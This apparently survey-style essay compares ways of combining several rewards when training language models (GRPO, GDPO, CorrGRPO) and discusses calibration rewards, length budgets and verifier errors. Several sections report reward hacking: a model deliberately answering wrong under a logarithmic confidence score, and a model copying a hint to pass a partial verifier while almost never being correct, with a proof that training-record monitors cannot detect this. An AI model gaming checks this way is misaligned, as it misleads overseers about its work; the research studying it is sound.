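The goals are compatible here, since note 1 scores best on both. But in GRPO, the checklist changes a note's advantage by only 0.2 in either direction, while the verifier changes it by 0.98. If the hotel trained on the checklist alone, the same difference in checklist scores would change the advantage by 1. Adding the verifier has therefore cut the push towards better checklist scores to a fifth of what it would be, even though good writing doesn't make the timetable check harder to pass.

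*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, uses GDPO because a reward with high variance can dominate the advantage even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

In an equal-weight sum, a gain of 0.2 on the checklist adds a fifth as much reward as a passed check. If the hotel chose the two scales with care, it is fair to say it got what it asked for. But often the scales are accidents of how somebody wrote the scoring program, and then the spread of the scores determines how much each goal counts.

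### What GDPO changed in practice

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues taught models to call software tools, using two rewards on different scales. The reward for a correct call runs from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right format is 0 or 1. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four outputs per prompt, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average percentages on BFCL-v3.

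| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| 3B | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| 3B | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

GRPO improved both measures, and GDPO improved both a little more. The GRPO policies were therefore below the frontier, and part of their shortfall on each goal came from the training method.

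Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also gives the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on the 1.5B model, again in five runs, accuracy was 29.3% and no answers had the correct format. During training, this variant matched GDPO on the correctness reward but never learned the format.

A likely explanation is that the division changes the balance between prompts. Within one group, it scales both rewards equally. But when all four outputs tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division enlarges that small difference to the same scale as the differences in other groups. Without the division, such groups have much less influence than groups whose correctness scores differ by several points.

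In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, each either 0 or 1. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 outputs per problem. The effects were largest on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit, both in per cent.

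| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

On AIME, GDPO beat GRPO on both goals with all three models, so part of GRPO's loss in accuracy came from a conflict created by training. All three GDPO models were still less accurate than before training, and these runs don't show whether the remaining loss reflects a true trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

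GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons across the five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, which is weaker than Liu and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO.

GDPO's treatment of rare failures may explain why the improvement in length was so regular. Suppose half of the 16 answers are right and only one is too long. In GDPO, the length reward contributes −3.9 to that answer's advantage before the batch step. In GRPO, it contributes between −1.5 and −1.9, depending on whether the answer is right. The penalty for the last few violations therefore stays large in GDPO, while in GRPO the variation in correctness weakens it.

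### When one reward is much easier

Giving two rewards equal spread does not treat them equally if one is much easier to learn. In the mathematics runs, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps with both GDPO and GRPO, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall after about 400 steps, while the longest answers grew longer again.

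The obvious remedy is to give the easy reward less weight. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for length on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight for correctness at 1. Lowering the weight for length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. The model needed only a small part of the training to learn brevity, so half the incentive for short answers was probably still enough.

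They then made the length reward conditional, so that only a correct answer can earn it. This applies the kind of gate described earlier to one term of the sum. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long right answer both earn 1. With the gate, the short wrong answer earns 0.

| Answer | Plain sum | With the length reward conditional on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 |
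| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The next table shows what this did to DeepSeek-R1-7B, again with accuracy first and overlong answers second.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| AMC | 82.9 / 57.2 | 83.8 / 0.6 | 82.9 / 8.6 | 84.0 / 0.3 | 85.9 / 3.8 |
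| Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6 | 60.2 / 1.1 | 59.1 / 10.3 | 59.7 / 0.4 | 60.8 / 6.2 |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model was more accurate than the untrained model and had far fewer overlong answers on all five benchmarks, including the two not shown. Shortening answers therefore didn't have to cause the original loss of accuracy on AIME. Keeping nearly every answer within the length limit may still reduce accuracy, since the more accurate model exceeded the limit in 12.3% of its AIME answers and the less accurate one in 0.2%.

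With GRPO, the condition helped accuracy only on AIME and lowered it on three of the other four benchmarks.

The condition also gives correctness more influence, because both rewards now depend on it. If every right answer in a group is short, the two rewards are identical and length has no separate effect. But this extra influence doesn't seem to fully explain why conditioning helps, because Liu and colleagues report that it gave better results on the goal they wanted to put first than adjusting the weights alone did. Conditioning also made the weights work as intended, so that lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers.

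The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B and 24,000 problems. One setting rewarded the model for the share of tests its code passed and, if it passed them all, for staying within the length limit. The other added a reward for code that runs without errors. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

| Benchmark | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
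|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Taco | 45.1 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 45.1 |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on every benchmark, at about the same length. With three, it passed about as many and had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. But adding the third reward under GDPO lowered the pass rate on every benchmark. On Taco, the pass rate fell by 3.3 points, while the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. Adding the same reward under GRPO raised the pass rate on three of the four benchmarks. Normalising rewards separately therefore doesn't guarantee that adding one will leave performance on the others intact, even when the new reward is as closely related to passing tests as running without errors.

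Other researchers have found smaller gains from GDPO. In Liang and colleagues' science experiments, GDPO clearly beat the plain sum on only one of three models. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report an average accuracy gain of two points when training models to answer questions about images, but the gain was only 0.1 points on each of two benchmarks for their Qwen2.5 model with the best preparatory training. They also saw rewards fall sharply late in most GRPO runs but not in GDPO runs, and they leave open whether separate normalisation is the cause.

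### Opposed rewards and the shared divisor

The spread of a sum also depends on how its parts vary together. For a verifier reward with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and a checklist reward with standard deviation $\sigma_c$,

$$\text{Var}(R_v + R_c) = \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_c$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation, between −1 and 1. It is negative when notes that do well on one reward tend to do badly on the other. The last term is twice their covariance. GRPO divides by the square root of this variance, so the relation between the two rewards affects the size of every advantage in the group.

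Suppose the two rewards have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2. If they are uncorrelated, the variance of their total is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and the divisor, which is the total's standard deviation, is 0.45. If their correlation is −0.8, the variance is 0.20 − 0.128 = 0.072 and the divisor is 0.27. A note whose total is 0.2 above the group's mean gets an advantage of 0.45 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. With a correlation of +0.8, it gets 0.35.

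For the same gain in total reward, GRPO therefore gives the largest advantages on prompts where the goals conflict and the smallest where a note can do well on both. Chen and colleagues add that the divisor can shrink towards zero when rewards offset each other, which turns noise into large advantages. GDPO tends to do the opposite. With equal weights, its typical advantage before the batch step is 1.9 when the correlation between the rewards is +0.8 and 0.63 when it is −0.8.

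Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, consider the dependence on correlation useful. Their only objection is that rewards with a large spread dominate it. In their example of four outputs and three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of the variance. Their method keeps the sum of the rewards but replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which don't depend on scale. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the divisor becomes $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$.

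Opposed rewards still inflate the advantages. When the correlation in the example goes from 0 to −0.8, the new divisor falls from 1.41 to 0.63, so the advantage for a given total becomes 2.2 times as large, compared with 1.7 times in ordinary GRPO.

CorrGRPO also can't restore the influence of a checklist reward that is heavily outweighed by the verifier reward within a group. It multiplies all advantages in a group by the same positive number, and Hu and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the direction of the group's contribution to the policy update. It only changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others and to any penalty for drifting from a reference model.

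The results are still better than GRPO's in most comparisons. In the coding experiment, Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, including ones for passing all tests and for speed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
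| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO barely differed from GRPO except at the largest size. Using CorrGRPO's divisor in GDPO's batch step didn't help either, averaging 48.21 against 48.88 for GDPO alone.

With all three models, CorrGRPO got a larger share of tool calls fully correct than GRPO did. It led by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points on a benchmark from outside the training data, and by 1.4 to 4.2 points on examples held out from the training data. There were only 80 held-out examples, so the second lead amounts to between one and three examples.

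The third experiment trained agents to complete a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. These goals can conflict because an agent can stay safe by doing nothing. On AgentDojo, the training environment, switching from GRPO to CorrGRPO raised the 3B model's task completion under attack from 66.9% to 84.4%, but also raised the share of successful attacks from 0 to 1.5%. This was a much better balance, although only task completion improved. On a separate benchmark, CorrGRPO's combined score for usefulness and security was 1.3 to 16.5 points higher than GRPO's across all three model sizes.

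Hu and colleagues also report a wider empirical Pareto frontier between solving problems and writing fast programs, and every point on it comes from CorrGRPO. When a new method moves the frontier outward, that is a sign of a training conflict, but these points come from models of different sizes, so they don't show the tradeoff for any one model. The point with the best speed comes from the 0.5B model, which solved only nine of the 228 test problems, and the researchers measured speed only on solved problems.

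Comparisons within one size are more informative. At all four sizes, CorrGRPO solved more of the test problems than GRPO and GDPO, and a larger share of its working programs ran faster than the reference solution. At 7B, CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of the problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO, and 51.4% of its working programs were faster than the reference, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. These results support the view that the conflict arises in training, though each model's speed score covers a different set of solved problems.

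### When separate normalisation amplifies the judge's noise

The checklist scores in the four-note example were 0.5 and 0.7. If they were 0.90 and 0.91, GDPO would still give the notes advantages of 2, 0, 0 and −2, so a hundredth of a point on the checklist would offset a failed timetable check. In GRPO, the same difference would raise or lower each note's advantage by only 0.01.

If the judge's random error caused the difference, the normalised checklist score is pure noise with the same influence as the verifier score. Random errors slow learning but average out over many prompts, unlike a consistent bias. If the judge scores long notes 0.01 higher than equally good short ones, GDPO turns that difference into a full-strength reward for length.

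Treating every checklist item as a separate reward can make this worse. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, uses GDPO when a judge scores separate test points. Suppose 16 outputs all meet a yes-or-no item, but the judge wrongly fails one of them. If the item is normalised separately, it contributes −3.9 to that output's normalised reward. If it is instead averaged with nine other items of equal weight, the error lowers the output's checklist score by 0.1. That lowers the normalised score by about 1 if the checklist scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

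A larger constant in the divisor would help. Chen and colleagues say that this constant, $\epsilon$, stabilises rewards that hardly vary, but they don't test this. Hu and colleagues use 0.000001 in their own method, which would make almost no difference to checklist scores of 0.90 and 0.91, whose standard deviation is 0.005. A constant of 0.05 would shrink the normalised values of those scores from ±1 to ±0.09, while scores of 0.5 and 0.7 would shrink only to ±0.67.

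Replacing scores with ranks would not solve the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method, GOPO, that keeps only the order of the outputs and discards the size of the reward differences, because a gap in a reward model's scores may mean nothing. But ranking treats the gap between 0.90 and 0.91 the same as the gap between 0.1 and 0.9, so random differences still count in full.

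The closest experimental evidence comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) split each caption into single claims and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with three equally weighted rewards that depend on judges: the share of claims that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers, and the quality of the language. In the table, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a language model answers questions from the caption alone, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

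| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards summed, then normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Rewards normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Separately, without the language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Summing the rewards before normalising them made the model worse than no training on all three benchmarks, while normalising them separately made it better on all three. The benefits of separate normalisation therefore outweighed any harm from the noise it amplified in these tests. Ye and colleagues also report that their method worked with three different judge models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because it doesn't vary the spread of the judge's scores or how often the judge is wrong. The result could be different with a judge whose scores are nearly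 all the same.

The last row shows a conflict that remained after the change in arithmetic. Including the language reward lowered DCScore by 1.4 points and CaptionQA by 1.3, but raised CapArena by 39. Without it, captions grew to nearly three times their original length, which helped a program answer questions but made them much less likely to win a direct comparison.

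## When can two rewards be maximised together in principle?

Rescaling rewards can't remove a conflict between the rewards themselves. But for some pairs of goals, a short proof shows that one policy can be best at both.

### Correct answers and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted a model to answer questions correctly and to state how confident it is in each answer. Their reward is

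$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The obvious worry is that a model could fail on purpose. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with confidence 0, loses nothing on the squared term.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

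The last form shows that the best confidence is $q = p$, and the answer then earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$. The best policy therefore gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. Suppose one bus time has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.3 chance. With the best confidence, the first earns 0.36, the second earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong time earns 0.

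The proof depends on the size of the reward for a right answer. If that reward were 0.5 instead of 1, the time with a 0.3 chance of being right would earn at best 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06, and failing on purpose would earn more. Damani and colleagues give the general condition for penalties that are lowest, on average, when the stated confidence is honest. A right answer must earn at least $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ for every confidence $p$, where $S(p,1)$ is the penalty when the answer is right and $S(p,0)$ is the penalty when it is wrong. With the squared error, this difference is $1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough.

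The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but its penalty has no upper limit. The penalty is $-\ln q$ when the answer is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. After this penalty, an honest answer, with $q = p$, earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average.

| Chance of being right | Best reward, squared error | Best reward, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
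| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Tripling the reward for a right answer lowers that threshold to about 13%, but no finite reward removes it. The developers still want both accuracy and honesty, so the conflict comes from the form of the reward term.

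Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0. The model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly with the squared error, but with the logarithmic score it answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the squared error. Damani and colleagues think the collapse depends on the data and model size. The prompts may matter too, because only the toy prompt explicitly offered the non-answer.

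The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach, so Damani and colleagues also trained a specialist on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, the joint policy was 62.1% accurate and the specialist 63.0%, while the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 for the joint policy and 0.37 for the specialist. On mathematics, the joint policy was 72.7% accurate with a gap of 0.10, and the specialist was 72.9% accurate with a gap of 0.26. With two other base models, the joint policy was 0.4 and 0.9 points less accurate than the specialist on HotpotQA. The joint policy was less accurate in all four comparisons, so joint training may have reduced accuracy slightly, but each difference was less than one percentage point.

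*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim-splitting system that uses the squared error in its verifier reward. The theorem doesn't cover this reward because the probability in it comes from the fact-checker, not from the policy.

### Budgets and contradictions

A single policy can maximise two average rewards exactly when every request has an output that earns the highest available score on both. On any request without such an output, every policy must score below the maximum on at least one reward.

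By this test, the two terms in Damani and colleagues' reward do conflict. The bus time with a 0.6 chance of being right is best for correctness but loses 0.24 on the confidence term, while a deliberately wrong time loses nothing. When the researchers trained a model on correctness and then on the confidence term alone, accuracy fell to zero and the confidence score became perfect. When they applied that term only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The goals of correctness and honesty are still compatible, because a model can get a small confidence penalty without being honest.

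A shared limit, such as one on length, can make the goals themselves conflict. Suppose the timetable program checks for four details, the checklist covers four other items, and each of the eight takes ten words. An 80-word note can earn full marks on both. If the hotel sends its notes as text messages of at most 60 words, only six of the eight fit.

| Details for the program | Items for the checklist | Verifier score | Checklist score |
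|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three notes lie on the Pareto frontier, and no training method can produce a 60-word note with full marks on both rewards. But the hotel can remove the trade-off by allowing 20 more words. It can also look for sentences that serve both purposes. For example, if naming the stop counted as both a timetable detail and a checklist item, the full note would need only 70 words.

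When two criteria contradict each other, adding words to a note can't satisfy both. Suppose the program rejects any note with two departure times, because it can't determine which one to check, while the checklist requires a later bus in case the guest misses the first. Every note then fails at least one of the two. The policy can vary how often it fails each, but its two pass rates add up to at most 100%. The hotel has to change one of the criteria, for example by changing the program to accept a second time after the words "or later".

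### Can developers spot a conflict before training?

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses a three-way classification from *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026). Broadly, two rewards are aligned if improving one tends to improve the other, orthogonal if it leaves the other unchanged, and in conflict if it tends to worsen the other.

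The library assigns these labels without training a policy. It represents each reward term as a direction in a reward model's activation space and computes the cosine similarity between each pair of directions. It labels a pair aligned if the similarity is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Other values get no label.

Such a label describes the reward model, but a trade-off also depends on what the policy can write. The hotel's two rewards are compatible at 80 words and conflict at 60, though the rewards themselves are the same. Nadaf also gives a reason to distrust linear measurements of this kind. In two reward models, a linear estimate of each component's contribution did not predict the effect of swapping that component's activations (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). This shows that a plausible linear reading can fail, but not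 that the conflict labels are wrong, because the test concerned a different tool in the library.

Developers could instead score a sample of outputs from the untrained policy and see whether the two rewards rise together, but this can overstate how compatible the rewards are. Early notes may be short and careless, so the better ones include both more timetable details and more checklist items. The two rewards are then positively correlated, and they conflict only when the notes reach 60 words and adding an item means removing another.

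We can still find some conflicts in advance, using algebra for the flaw in the logarithmic score, a word count for the shortage of space, and careful reading for the clash over departure times. A label based on similarity or correlation is weaker evidence than any of these, and it may need revising as the policy improves.

### Quality that neither reward mentions

Even two fully compatible rewards can lead to bad notes if both leave out something guests need. Checking the two rewards against each other won't reveal this problem, because the conflict is between the rewards and what people want.

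Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a simple model. People care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of all four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The reward mentions only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, training might go like this:

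| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rewarded total rises throughout. The true total rises at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce, and then falls below its starting value.

The general theorem rests on strong assumptions. True value and resource use must both rise continuously with every attribute, so lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees resources for a mentioned one. The reward must also rise with every attribute it mentions, and the system must maximise it within the resource limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these assumptions, if the system settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum.

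That minimum may be harmless, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. The theorem applies to any level of true value, however low, for which the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or makes the world worse than that level. If an unmentioned attribute can also fall far enough, full optimisation ends at or below that level. This is because, in the state with the highest reward among those that are still good enough, lowering the unmentioned attribute slightly makes room to raise a mentioned one, which increases the reward. The state with the highest reward overall therefore can't be among the good ones.

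The recommendation example doesn't fully meet these assumptions. The squares grow again below zero, so a negative value for diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them. This is why the true total stops at 14.1 instead of falling without limit.

How far the theorem applies to written text depends on whether the quality left out of the rewards competes with the rewarded ones for a limited resource, such as space. Suppose neither of the hotel's rewards mentions whether the directions come in a sensible order. In a 60-word message, phrases such as "after you cross the bridge" take up space that could hold another timetable detail, so training may favour dropping them. Without a word limit, a sensible order may not reduce either reward, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to disappear. Real checklists also leave things out, but the harm depends on which things.

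Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The first is to hold constant every attribute that the reward omits. If the system can do this, a suitable reward for the other attributes tracks true value exactly. A penalty for drifting from a reference model is a crude version of this remedy, since it discourages all change, including improvements. The second is to revise the reward during training so that it always includes the attributes whose improvement currently adds the most value for the resources used. In the table, developers would change the reward midway. To notice the need in time, they would have to measure the attributes that the reward omits.

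### When the verifier checks only part of the answer

A policy can also lose quality when no resource is scarce and the best outputs satisfy every goal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. A policy that always answers correctly would earn the highest reward, so approval and correctness don't trade off. But a policy that always gives a wrong answer the verifier accepts would earn just as much.

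If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of the answers and a share $h$ of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is $p(1-h)$. Suppose training raises acceptance from 60% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 50% to 80%. The reward rises by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 18%.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, which helps them become more common. Learning to tell correct answers apart from rejected ones can also make accepted errors more or less likely. In their simplest example, with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, whichever accepted answer is already more common gains on the other. In a simulated choice task, reward and correctness both rose when errors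 made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also prove that the training record alone isn't enough to detect the problem. If the verifier gives the same verdicts, the prompts, answers, rewards and updates are the same whether all accepted answers are correct or many are wrong. So no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. The proof covers methods that must work whichever accepted answers are wrong. Someone who knows the task may still recognise suspicious answers. The results on how errors grow assume a fixed verifier and exact, continuous updates, which real training only approximates.

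A checklist reward could supply the missing information, but only if its judge can distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It would then help with the first goal instead of competing with it.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Moya and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with five random seeds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

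In other runs, they audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to push down the probability of accepted errors, adjusting each update so that it should not slow the rise in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2% were. The verifier accepts every correct answer, so the policy trained with full auditing had an acceptance rate of at least 97.2%. The model could therefore do well on both correctness and acceptance, and ordinary GRPO gave up almost all correctness for an acceptance rate at most 2.2 percentage points higher.

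The hint and the demonstrations of copying made this failure easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary training. The audits could also compare each answer with a known correct version, which few writing tasks have.

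## Did a claim-checking system trained on both rewards avoid a trade-off?

Magomere and colleagues at JPMorgan AI Research state that the two goals "need not be traded off". Their system, Distill-Align-Decompose (DAD), splits sentences into short claims for a fact-checker. They trained it on a verifier reward for correct verdicts and a checklist reward for well-made claims. The results support half of the statement. Adding the checklist did not measurably lower verdict accuracy, but nobody tested whether adding the verifier lowered the quality of the claims.

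### Splitting sentences for a fact-checker

A long answer from a language model often mixes true and false statements, so many fact-checking systems use a model called a decomposer to split each sentence into subclaims. A search then finds evidence for each subclaim, and a verifier estimates the probability that the evidence supports it. In the strictest version, a sentence counts as supported only if every subclaim is.

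One test sentence gives Harrison Ford's date and place of birth and describes his parents, a former radio actress and an advertising executive. DAD turned it into four correct subclaims, and the verifier approved the sentence. VeriScore, an earlier prompt-based method, produced the false subclaim that Ford's father was a former radio actress. FActScore, an older method, added trivia such as "1942 is a year". With either of these earlier methods, the verifier rejected the sentence, even though it is true.

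Splitting a claim can introduce errors, so it doesn't always help. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper behind the verifier that DAD trains with, tested splitting with a fixed document as evidence. It made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checkers. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that the benefit depends on whether each subclaim has its own evidence. On one dataset, splitting with separate evidence for each subclaim raised balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each type of claim, by 4.9 points. When every subclaim came with the evidence for the whole claim, balanced accuracy barely changed on that dataset and fell by 5.2 points on another.

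DAD searches separately for each subclaim, which is the setup where splitting a claim can help. A subclaim that names its subject and gives the date makes a better search query, so a checklist reward for names and dates should also help the verifier.

### How DAD learns to split

The policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model. Along with each sentence, it receives the original question and up to two sentences on either side. The prompt lists four steps: pick out the checkable part of the sentence, rewrite that part so it makes sense alone, note relations such as cause or order in time, and split the result into minimal facts.

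The policy first learns by imitating a much larger model with 405 billion parameters. The larger model followed the same prompt on about 15,700 sentences, and the policy learned to reproduce 13,700 of its usable answers. This warm start teaches the policy the output format and a basic ability to split sentences, so that reinforcement learning doesn't begin with mostly useless outputs.

The reinforcement learning stage uses about 2,300 passages from biographies written by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, each with a label for whether it is true. The policy writes eight outputs per passage, and each output earns the plain sum of three rewards:

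$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{ver}} + r_{\text{checklist}}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The format reward gives 0.4 for having the required tags, 0.1 for putting them in order, 0.4 for a list that a program can read, and 0.1 for a list without blanks.

For the verifier reward, the system collects evidence for each subclaim and asks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the verifier, for the probability $p_i$ that the evidence supports it. It combines the $m$ probabilities into a geometric mean and compares that with the label $\ell$, which is 1 for a true passage and 0 for a false one:

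$$\bar p = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}, \qquad r_{\text{ver}} = 1 - (\bar p - \ell)^2$$

Magomere and colleagues call this the dense version. They also tried a sparse version, which gives 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For the checklist reward, a 70-billion-parameter judge answers five questions about each subclaim.

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Is it one complete sentence that makes one verifiable proposition? | Gate |
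| Could a reader find the right evidence from the subclaim alone? | 0.40 |
| Does it name people, events and relations explicitly? | 0.30 |
| Does it include any qualifiers it needs, such as a time or a source? | 0.15 |
| Does it avoid adding information? | 0.15 |

A subclaim that fails the gate scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the usual weighted average over the questions that apply. For example, "He joined the bank in 1998" names neither the person nor the bank, so it would probably fail the questions on evidence and names and score 0.30. An output's checklist reward is the geometric mean of its subclaims' scores, so a single subclaim that fails the gate reduces it to zero, though the output keeps its verifier reward.

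### An example of the two rewards pulling apart

Suppose the policy is asked to split a true sentence: "The Station Hotel opened in 1931, has 40 rooms and belongs to the Berg family." It can write three subclaims or leave the sentence whole. In a false version, "has a rooftop pool" replaces "belongs to the Berg family." All the outputs have perfect format, but the unsplit sentences fail the gate because they contain more than one proposition.

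| Sentence | Output | Verifier's probabilities | Verifier reward | Checklist reward | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Three subclaims | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2.87 |
| True | One claim | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| False | Three subclaims | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 2.76 |
| False | One claim | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.51 |

Under the verifier reward alone, the true sentence gets a higher reward if it is left whole. Splitting it isolates the ownership claim, for which the search found little evidence, so the verifier gives that claim a lower probability and the reward falls. For the false sentence, splitting gets the higher reward. The whole sentence gets a probability of 0.7 because most of it is true, while the claim about the pool gets 0.1 on its own.

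A policy trained only on the verifier reward could therefore learn to split sentences more finely or more coarsely, depending on how many training sentences are true and how often the verifier gives uncertain verdicts on true details. The checklist reward favours splitting in both cases.

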